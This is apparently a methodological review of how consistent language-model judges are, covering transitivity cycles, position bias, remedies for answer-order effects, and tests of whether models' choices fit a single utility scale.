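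where the sum runs over all the items. Dividing by the largest possible number of cycles and subtracting the result from 1 gives the coefficient of consistency, ζ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. In a large set at most about a quarter of the triples can be cycles, so ζ is roughly 1 minus four times the cycle rate. A judge with cycles in 5% of triples has a ζ of about 0.8.

The 25% baseline applies only if the judge always picks a side. Many researchers ask for each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree. A judge can then prefer A to B and B to C but tie A with C, which breaks transitivity without forming a cycle. With wins, losses and ties, three items have 27 possible patterns, and 14 of them break transitivity. A judge that picked among the three outcomes at random would therefore break transitivity 52% of the time. Rates that include ties look much worse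 than rates of outright cycles, and the two are not comparable.

### How large is the contradiction?

Counting cycles treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a graded measure based on win rates. Xu and colleagues predict each of the three rates in a triple from the other two with the Bradley–Terry model, measure the distance between prediction and observation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the three results.

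HodgeRank, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, splits a whole set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in circles. It starts with a number Y for each pair, such as the log odds of A over B, and finds the scores that minimise

Σ ( Y(A,B) − (s(A) − s(B)) )²

The score differences are the ranking part of the log odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part. For example, suppose a judge chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 40%. The log odds are 0.85, 0.85 and −0.41. The best-fitting scores are 0.15 for A, 0 for B and −0.15 for C. Subtracting the score differences from the log odds leaves 0.70 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. This cyclic part makes up 92% of the total sum of squares. If the judge chose A over C 75% of the time instead, it would make up about 4%.

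In larger sets, Pokharel and colleagues divide the remainder into a "curl" component, which captures cycles among three items, and a "harmonic" component, which captures contradictions around longer loops. The harmonic component can appear only when some pairs are missing from the data.

The cyclic part is not zero in the 75% example because both graded measures, when applied to log odds, detect any departure from Bradley–Terry, not only cycles. A judge that chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 99% of the time each has no cycle in its preferences. But the second and third rates imply, under Bradley–Terry, that it should choose A over B only 50% of the time. This judge would score about 0.13 on Xu and colleagues' measure using natural logarithms, where a perfect fit to Bradley–Terry scores zero.

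### Cycles on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of cycles in AI judges. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Both judges date from 2023 and are several generations behind current models, so their cycle rates are weak evidence about the judges a developer would choose today.

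Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three models, with large or small gaps in ability between the models. They showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probability that the judge gave to each answer over the four calls. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and also repeated the count without this rule.

| Models whose answers the judge compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
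|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (large gaps) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 20.9% to 22.9%. These rates include ties, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's should not be compared with the 25% expected from a coin-flipping judge. Without the tie band, neither judge exceeded 3%.

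GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most when all three models were closely matched. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all triples from a pool of 20 models, with violations peaking as the gaps in ability approached zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern. Its verdicts depended so heavily on the order of the answers that most were near 50% after averaging over both orders.

The low rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo without the tie band also don't show that it judges well. Xu and colleagues suspect that after they averaged out the effect of answer order, other fixed biases decided the outcome, such as a preference for longer answers. Such a bias can keep the rate low, because a judge that chooses only by length never forms a cycle.

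### Cycles and the order of presentation

To find out how much of the intransitivity came from position bias, Xu and colleagues separated out the instructions on which the judge favoured the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. With GPT-4-Turbo judging the three closely matched models, 217 of the 805 instructions met this condition. The judge's preferences were intransitive on only 1 of those 217 (0.5%), compared with 67 of the other 588 (11.4%). With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of instructions did not meet the condition.

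Violations also became more common as the judge's probabilities shifted more between the two answer orders. Position bias is an obvious explanation, but answers of nearly equal quality could also produce this pattern, because they make a judge more sensitive to order and its preferences easier to reverse.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the remaining violations that position bias can't be the only cause. They suggest that a judge's own criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are similar. One case in 217 is weak evidence for this. Other prompts produced 0 to 10 such cases, and the most came from a prompt that let the judge declare ties.

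Xu and colleagues found that averaging over both answer orders reduced transitivity violations by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, compared with showing the answers in a random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations because it turned many biased verdicts into ties.

### From single answers to leaderboards

Contradictions on individual instructions mostly disappear when researchers average over many instructions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 20 models with one another and found no outright cycle in the overall results. A cycle appeared only when they reduced each comparison to a single call in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B then beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

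The choice of baseline still changed the leaderboard. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model, so Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average, two rankings had 61% of positions in common.

The rankings differ because the average win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though there were no cycles between models. If it held, a higher-ranked model would do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and every baseline would give the same order. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o only 68%. Two models can easily have different strengths that balance out in a direct comparison but not against a third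 model. Some of the changes in position may also be sampling error, since several of the models differ by only a point or two.

Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. After a correction for answer length, the Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. To save money, they also tested a scheme that matches each new model only against opponents of similar strength. It did almost as well, and the number of matches it needs grows with the logarithm of the leaderboard's size. A single score per model can therefore be useful even when the judge's verdicts on individual instructions don't fit one.

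### Newer judges

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These are the highest rates for large judges in recent work. The count leaves out some triples in which the first verdicts rule out a cycle. A judge that chose at random would therefore produce cycles in more than 25% of the remaining triples, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

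Researchers who show the judge each pair in both orders find far fewer cycles. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini to compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. Each article had four summaries of nearly equal length, which gives four triples per article and 800 in total. They kept a triple only if the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. They tested each judge with the article placed before the summaries and with it placed after. In each of the eight combinations of judge and article position, at most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cycles, and four combinations had none.

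In the worst combinations, however, only 117 to 161 of the 800 triples remained. Even with no cycles among 117 triples, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. The remaining triples may also be unrepresentative, because a judge may be more likely to give the same verdict in both orders when the comparison is easy. The result supports an ordinal scale for triples on which a judge's verdicts are stable, but leaves the question open for the rest.

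Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, kept the unstable pairs and counted them as ties. Their six judges, which included GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and small models from the Ministral-3 and Gemma-3 families, compared 200 excerpts from school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. The rate of outright cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts, but between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples broke transitivity, nearly always through ties.

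In the highest-stakes application, Pokharel and colleagues used language models to decide who should receive help first. The models compared households seeking homeless services in St. Louis, in three sets of 325 to 698, and patients arriving at an emergency department, in one set of 500. The models compared a random 40% of the possible pairs in each set, because comparing them all would have cost too much. Pokharel and colleagues counted cycles only in triples where all three pairs had been compared, which gives an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate.

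All three judges were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their ζ values ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which corresponds to cycles in about 2% to 5% of triples. Llama was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets, and Qwen was usually the least. But Qwen's final rankings agreed best across two runs of the whole process, again on all four datasets. Counting cycles within one run can't show whether a judge would give the same ranking again. A method that picked a new random ranking for each run would never produce a cycle, even though its rankings would be useless.

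Pokharel and colleagues also report that the cycle rate stayed the same as they added people to the set. They contrast this with a simulated Bradley–Terry judge, whose rate falls rapidly, and infer that the models' errors don't become rarer as the gap between two cases widens. This inference doesn't hold, because they varied the set's size by drawing random subsets of one pool. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the pool, so the expected rate would have stayed the same for any judge. In the simulation, each added item extended the range of scores, so more of the triples contained items that were far apart and easy to rank.

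### Low averages and affected documents

A dataset can have a low average cycle rate even when a large share of its documents contain a cycle. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1 on 30 news articles with eight summaries each. The judges compared the summaries of each article on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Average cycle rates ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion.

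The share of articles with a cycle is much higher than the share of cyclic triples, mostly because each article has many triples. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if each triple had an independent 0.8% chance of being cyclic, 36% of articles would contain at least one cycle. In Llama's coherence judgments, 0.8% of triples were cyclic and 33% of articles contained at least one cycle.

Cycles cluster in particular articles when the rate is higher. On coherence, an average of 4.1% of Mistral's triples were cycles. If cycles were independent, about 90% of articles would have at least one, but only 50% did. Cycles can cluster because a single inconsistent verdict can create several of them. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, that verdict creates a cycle with each of the six summaries in between. On the worst article, 17 of Mistral's 56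 triples were cycles, more than the 14 expected from coin flips. No coherence ranking based on Mistral's verdicts can be trusted for that article, even though the average rate over all 30 articles is low.

Gupta and Kumar made three calls for each pair. Three calls can't be split evenly between the two orders in which a pair can be shown, so position bias may account for some of these cycles. They also reversed the smallest set of verdicts that would remove every cycle, but this did not reliably bring the judges' rankings closer to human ones.

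Their second diagnostic uses pointwise scores. The judge rates each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers measure how far its ratings are from human ratings on a sample. They then put a range around each new rating that is wide enough to include the human rating at least 90% of the time, a technique called conformal prediction. For relevance, the range covered about three of the five possible ratings on average. For fluency and consistency, it usually covered nearly all five, so the judge's rating was almost uninformative. Fluency also had the largest share of articles with cycles for two of the four judges, and tied for the largest for a third. Gupta and Kumar explain that nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left little to tell them apart.

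They also recommend using the width of the range as a warning about individual summaries. This is less convincing, because the margin is the same for every summary that a judge rates on a given criterion. The range narrows only when the rating is close to 1 or 5 and the end of the scale cuts it off, so for a given judge and criterion, the width adds no information beyond the rating.

### Fewer cycles do not mean better judgments

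Written reasoning can make a judge more accurate and also make it contradict itself more often, so transitivity is not a reliable measure of a judge's quality. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares judges that explain themselves before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. On MT-Bench, a set of questions with human verdicts on the answers, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.6% to 86.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 63.0% to 76.2%. It also raised the share of triples that broke transitivity, from 2.2% to 2.6% for GPT-4o and from 21.8% to 23.4% for Llama.

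These increases are small. The accuracy gain did not hold on another benchmark, RewardBench, where reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. But Xu and colleagues saw a much larger increase in contradictions with GPT-4-Turbo. On the three closely matched models, reasoning raised the number of instructions with a violation from 68 to 153, even though the judge's verdicts changed less often when the order of the responses changed.

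A likely reason is that reasoning makes a judge more decisive. Wang and colleagues found that after writing an explanation, a judge puts nearly all its probability on one verdict. Suppose that without reasoning it gives answer A a 90% chance when A comes first and a 30% chance when A comes second. The average is 60%, a slight preference for A. With reasoning, the two figures might become 100% and 0%, which average to a tie. Consistent with this, Llama's violations without reasoning fell from 21.8% to 2.3% when Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner, instead of combining two final verdicts.

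They also tested a method in which the judge sees one answer at a time and gives a probability for every score from 1 to 9. The winner of a pair is the answer more likely to have the higher score when one score is drawn at random from each answer's probabilities. This method can produce cycles, as can happen with certain sets of unusually numbered dice, but it did so in at most 0.6% of triples.

Brocai and Becker tested whether transitivity predicts accuracy. For each of their six judges and two sets of texts, they compared the ranking implied by the judge's verdicts with the human ranking. Judges with fewer violations tended to rank more accurately (correlation −0.61), but with only 12 data points this could be chance (p = 0.17). Gemma-3-4B broke transitivity in 27% of triples on the school texts, nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking was about as close to the teachers'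 (0.68 against 0.69). Gemma couldn't separate texts of similar difficulty, but it got enough of the large differences right to recover most of the order. How often a judge gave the same verdict whichever text came first, on pairs that humans had placed far apart, was the best predictor of accuracy (correlation 0.90).

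## Does position bias rule out a scale?

If a judge changes its verdict when two answers swap places, the verdict can't depend only on the values it assigns to the answers. The judge may still assign each answer a value and add an amount that depends on position. In that case it has a scale, and researchers can try to recover it from the biased verdicts. How well they succeed depends on how regular the bias is and how they combine the verdicts from the two orders.

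### A judge with a constant bias

In the simplest model, position adds a constant b to the log odds:

log odds of choosing the first answer = s(first) − s(second) + b

Here s is a Bradley–Terry score, and b is positive if the judge favours the answer shown first. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes the model from Davidson and Beaver (1977). *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) calls b a "home advantage".

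Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 and the bias toward the first answer is 2. When A comes first, the log odds of choosing it are 2.5, so it wins 92.4% of the time. When A comes second, they are 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and it wins 18.2% of the time. Without the bias, A would win 62.2% of the time.

Averaging the two probabilities gives 55.3%, below the true 62.2%. Averaging the two log odds gives 0.5, which recovers the true value. If researchers record only the more likely verdict in each order, they see the judge pick whichever answer comes first, and the pair looks like a tie.

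Showing a pair in only one order can't separate preference from bias, because log odds of 2.5 could also come from a difference of 2.5 and no bias. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that showing the same pair in both orders does separate them. Cai and colleagues show that researchers don't have to do this for every pair. If the judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A, the score differences cancel and the log odds add up to three times the bias. But if every new AI system's answer comes first against a fixed baseline, a bias of 2 can't be distinguished from a baseline that is 2 points worse.

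If A, B and C are close in value, a strong position bias turns the same loop into a cycle of verdicts. This fits what Xu, Ruis and colleagues found, that GPT-4-Turbo's violations of transitivity nearly disappeared where it gave the same verdict in both orders.

### How averaging distorts distances

With a constant bias, averaging the probabilities preserves the order of the answers. The better answer always averages above 50%, and its win rate rises with the difference in value. But averaging also shrinks the distances between answers. In the example, the log odds fall from 0.5 to 0.21.

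*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this effect for nearly equal answers. Let D be the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. Averaging multiplies small differences by about 1 − D². With a bias of 2, the two probabilities are 88.1% and 11.9%, so D is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42.

Larger differences shrink proportionally less. A true difference of 2 becomes 1.05 and a difference of 4 becomes 2.74, so the result is not the same scale in a different unit. If A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the averaged win rates are 74.1% for A over B, 74.1% for B over C and 93.9% for A over C. Bradley–Terry predicts 89.1% for the third rate from the first two. A loop test on averaged rates would therefore find a violation, even though this judge follows a Bradley–Terry scale perfectly apart from its position bias.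 Cai and colleagues warn that a Bradley–Terry fit to averaged data is usually wrong for this reason.

The distortion matters most when researchers combine several judges, because a judge with a strong position bias looks insensitive to quality. Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets. On one dataset, averaging the two orders reduced Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity to 54% of its value in a fit with a position term, though the median across 15 judges was 93%. On another, MT-Bench, adding a position term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to the top of the ranking, matching human votes.

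Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the shrinkage that 1 − D² predicts and the shrinkage they observed, both in logarithms. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because they fitted the same verdicts with and without the position term. When the orders are balanced and the quality gaps are small, the fitting equations produce a shrinkage ratio close to 1 − D² whatever the verdicts are. Adding a position term also reduced the model's prediction error (log loss) on new questions by 14% to 23%, which is better evidence. A constant bias therefore captures a good part of the position effect, though perhaps not all of it.

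### When the bias varies

Data from a single pair can't refute the additive model, because any log odds of choosing A in the two orders can be split into a preference (half their sum) and a bias (half their difference). With many pairs, researchers can check whether the bias is the same for every pair and whether the preferences sum to zero around loops such as A–B, B–C, C–A. A Bradley–Terry scale can still fit the preferences if the bias varies between pairs, but not if the preferences around a loop don't sum to zero.

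If the bias differs from pair to pair but is equally strong in both orders of any one pair, averaging the log odds over the two orders still removes it, but averaging the probabilities can produce the wrong ranking. For example, if A is better than B by 1 and the judge has no bias on that pair, A wins 73.1% of the time. If A is better than C by 1.5 but the bias on that pair is 3, A's average is only 58.6%. C then seems closer to A than B does, although C is worse than B.

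A bias that depends on the individual answer causes a different problem. Suppose long answers gain one point of log odds when shown first and nothing when shown second. Averaging the log odds over the two orders gives every long answer a half-point bonus over short ones. The judge has a different value for the same long answer in each position, and taking their mean is only a convention.

Researchers most often mention that position bias depends on how close two answers are in quality. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) write in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that Shi and colleagues (2025) argued that the quality gap strongly affects position bias, while the difference in length does not. Reversal rates alone can't establish this, because a constant bias also reverses verdicts more often when the answers are close. With a constant bias of 2, two sampled verdicts, one in each order, differ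 77% of the time when the quality gap is 0.5 and 27% of the time when it is 3.

A better test is to estimate the bias in log odds separately for close and distant pairs, or for pairs with different lengths, and check whether letting it vary improves predictions on new pairs. Adding a length term to the model is not enough, because that term captures a general preference for long answers, not a change in position bias with length. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes a length term, a position term, and an adjustment to the position term for each judge, but its position effect is the same at every length.

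### What a swap test measures

Published swap tests give very different results. On 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25%, a small Qwen model on 44% and Llama3-8B on 76%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) instead measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, this gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

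A judge can have little net position bias and still reverse many of its choices when the order is swapped, if the reversals go in both directions. In Zarei and colleagues' study of news summaries, when the summaries came before the article, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and whichever came second on 12.3%. Its net bias was about half a percentage point, but swapping the order reversed nearly 24% of its choices.

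Some of those reversals are noise. An unbiased judge that prefers A with a probability of 62.2% would contradict itself on 47% of swaps, the same rate as on two identical calls. Repeated calls in a fixed order are therefore the right baseline. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs from two small OpenAI judges, and on average 13.6% went against the majority. Yagubyan randomised the order between calls, so this figure may mix noise with position bias. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts on 50 of their 200 articles. About 15% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts changed, so noise could explain more than half of its reversals. Only 1.6% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed, compared with a reversal rate of 46% in the same layout, so nearly all of its reversals came from the swap.

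### Summaries next to an article

Zarei and colleagues required AI judges to pick the better of two summaries of an article. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of choices, depending on the judge and on whether the article appeared above or below the summaries.

The direction of the bias depended on the layout. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek chose the summary placed first both times on 52.3% of pairs and the one placed second both times on 1.0%. With the article below, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. We therefore can't use a bias estimated with one prompt to correct verdicts from another.

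With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's bias was not constant even within one layout. With the article below, it chose the second summary twice on 35.8% of pairs and the first twice on 10.2%. If its bias had favoured the second summary on every pair, only noise could have made it choose the first one twice. Its verdicts rarely changed on repeated calls, so noise could account for at most about 3% of pairs. Its bias must therefore have favoured the first summary on some pairs and the second on others. This doesn't rule out a scale, because a bias that varies by pair can still cancel. Checking whether it does would require log odds, which single verdicts don't provide.

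The two summaries in a reversed pair were barely more alike than those in a pair with a stable winner. Average similarity, measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts, was 0.876 for reversed pairs and 0.868 for stable ones. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when little else separates two summaries. Their data are consistent with this, but summaries with similar wording can differ in quality, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bias grows as summaries get closer in quality.

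When the judge was allowed to answer "equal", the share of pairs on which the two orders led to different verdicts rose in six of the eight combinations. In the layout with the article above, GPT-5-mini's outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek answered "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, and its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The change in wording alone seems to have strengthened its preference for the first summary.

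The additive model may partly explain why the option to answer "equal" can fail. Suppose a judge has a bias of 2 toward the first answer and says "equal" whenever its log odds of picking that answer are within 1 of zero. When two answers are equally good, its log odds are 2, so it picks the first. It says "equal" only when the first answer is worse by between 1 and 3 points. A judge that sees the answers in only one order can therefore call them equal when they clearly differ in value.

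The option to answer "equal" worked better when the judge first assessed each summary on its own in writing and then compared the two on four separate criteria. Adding both the option and the written assessments cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65% compared with separate criteria alone. Disagreement remained highest on informativeness, with a median of 42.7%, and lowest on fluency, with 4.0%. But the judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. A scale built from these more consistent verdicts would have many ties and few measured distances.

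### A separate bias for each judge

BayesJudge estimates each judge's bias from verdicts with the answer order swapped, updating as they arrive, and also estimates the errors of human raters. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs of summaries from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings, and allowed the judges to declare ties. Forced choices alone can't distinguish a preference from a tie. If a judge picks A 60% of the time, it may have a real preference, or it may find the answers equal 80% of the time and split those cases 60 to 40.

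The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. A negative estimate means the model favoured the second answer. The shifts in log odds were twice as large: −0.22, −1.14 and −4.70. The range of plausible values for DeepSeek-V4-Flash included zero. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 comparisons and the first in both orders on one.

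GPT-4o-mini chose the summary shown first in both orders on 27 comparisons, and the one shown second in both orders on 273. Under the additive model, the ratio of the first count to the second is e^(2b), however much the summaries differ in quality. This gives a rough value for b of −1.16, very close to the Bayesian estimate.

These results show that judges differ greatly in their bias, but they can't show that a scale exists. BayesJudge gives every comparison its own preference strength and doesn't require the strengths for A over B, B over C and A over C to be compatible, so it would fit a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A just as easily. Zhang and colleagues also model only position bias, and note that length and other factors affect real judgments. Cai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues fit one score per AI system across many prompts, so their models don't test whether individual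 answers fall on a scale either.

### Position effects in scoring rubrics

Pointwise scoring removes the rival answer but not every position effect. The judge picks a score from a rubric, which lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues gave six open-weight judges a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B picked the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. When one prompt asked about several criteria, their order also affected the scores.

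If a rubric lists scores from 1 to 5, a bias towards the last option raises scores, but unevenly, because an answer that already gets a 5 can't go higher. The distances between scores then depend partly on the rubric's order. Reordering the rubric also changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, since each prompt had just four answers and a single order tends to produce whole-number scores.

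Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for the strongly biased judges. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

### What each remedy does to the scale

For the pair with a difference of 0.5 and a bias of 2, the common remedies would give the following results if the judge sampled its verdicts independently and researchers made enough calls:

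| Method | Win rate of A | Log odds | Effect on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A first | 92.4% | 2.50 | Adds the bias to the difference |
| Average the probabilities | 55.3% | 0.21 | Shrinks differences unevenly |
| Count an inconsistent pair as a tie, worth half a win | 55.3% | 0.21 | Same as averaging the probabilities |
| Discard inconsistent pairs | 73.1% | 1.00 | Doubles every difference |
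| Average the log odds | 62.2% | 0.50 | Recovers the differences |
| Fit a constant for position | 62.2% | 0.50 | Recovers the differences if the bias is constant |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting inconsistent pairs as ties. This rule has the same expected result as averaging the probabilities, so it distorts distances in the same way.

Discarding inconsistent pairs cancels the position bias. This method keeps a pair only if the same answer wins in both orders, and in this example the odds that A wins both rather than B are e^2.5 × e^−1.5 = e^1. Every difference between answers doubles, which only changes the unit of the scale. However, the method discards 77% of the comparisons in this example, and it discards close pairs most often, so researchers learn least about the answers that are hardest to separate.

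Averaging log odds works even when the bias varies by pair, as long as it is equally strong in both orders, but it needs accurate probabilities. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on one verdict has very large log odds, and a change from 99.9% to 99.99% would move the average by more than 1 point. Fitting a constant to many verdicts avoids this problem and can make the second call unnecessary. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) reweights a judge's probabilities until each position wins half the time, which amounts to adding a constant to the log odds. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) builds a similar constant into the model that produces the scores. Neither method fully removes a bias that changes from pair to pair, as GPT-4o-mini's did on the summaries.

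If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, methods that use only its verdicts can't measure how far apart the two answers in a pair are. Suppose position bias adds 2 to the value of whichever answer is in the favored position. The swap test, which shows the judge each pair in both orders, then records a win only if the answers differ by more than 2, and a tie if they differ by less. If A, B and C have values of 3, 1.5 and 0, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Brocai and Becker found this pattern, inconsistent ties without cycles, in all six of their judges. A judge with a utility scale and a constant position bias would also produce it.

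## Does one scale plus random noise explain the choices?

A judge that has a utility scale can still contradict itself if it has a position bias or if its verdicts vary from one call to the next. Most researchers assume that each item has one value and that noise and bias alone explain the contradictions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found strong support for this assumption in language models' choices between possible states of the world. Chawla and colleagues tested it on jokes, moral dilemmas and factual questions, and concluded that no single ranking could explain the choices, whatever the form of the noise.

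### Preferences over 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed these in pairs to 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary language models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The models could reply only "A" or "B". The question is about the model's own preferences, not the quality of an answer.

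They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. Covering all 124,750 pairs would have taken too many queries, so they selected 8,965 in rounds. After each round they fitted a Thurstone model and chose new pairs mainly from outcomes with similar means and few comparisons so far. The final fit has a mean and a spread for each outcome, 1,000 parameters in all. Each outcome was compared with about 36 others.

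Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on randomly chosen pairs of outcomes that they had left out of the fitting. GPT-4o more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. This percentage tended to be higher for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

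Part of that rise may be because more capable models were generally more decisive. GPT-4o, for example, gave its more common answer to a question 90.3% of the time on average. When a model splits its 20 answers almost evenly, chance determines which outcome gets the majority, so no set of utilities can predict it.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that cycles become rarer as models become more capable, falling below 1% of triples in the largest models. GPT-4o's rate is somewhat higher, at about 2.5% if the reported logarithm of −1.61 is to base 10, as in the first version of the paper. In base 10, the random model's rate is 33%. Coin flips should produce 25%, so the measure may not be a simple count of cycles, but GPT-4o's rate is still far below the random model's.

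The result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven models on religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, warns that survey-style findings about language models' cultural values can result from how the evaluation is designed. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them, introducing typing errors, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long programming tasks. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But every version forced a choice, so these checks don't show what would happen if the model could call two outcomes equal. The outcome descriptions also leave the rest of the world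 unspecified, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a cure for cancer adds little for a model that assumes one already exists.

### Order effects as indifference

Even capable models sometimes chose the same letter in both orders. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated letter as a learned way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. As evidence, they show that the fitted utilities are much more accurate on held-out pairs when they average over the two orders, which turns a repeated letter into an even split.

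A constant position bias would produce the same results, because it too determines the choice only when the two options are close in value. GPT-4o's choices about the car are therefore compatible with a utility scale, but they don't show whether it repeats the same letter because it is indifferent or because the bias outweighs a weak preference.

### Do the utilities predict choices between lotteries?

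The utilities come from choice rates, which need not measure how much better one outcome is than another. Lotteries offer a separate check. Mazeika and colleagues had the models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and estimated each lottery's utility from those choices. They then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by probability. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $100 has a utility of 1, the even lottery should have a utility of 0.5. If the utilities only ranked the outcomes, there would be no reason to expect this.

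The average error shrank as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.87 in the NeurIPS version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues. They found a similar trend for uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the expected utility over the individual candidates.

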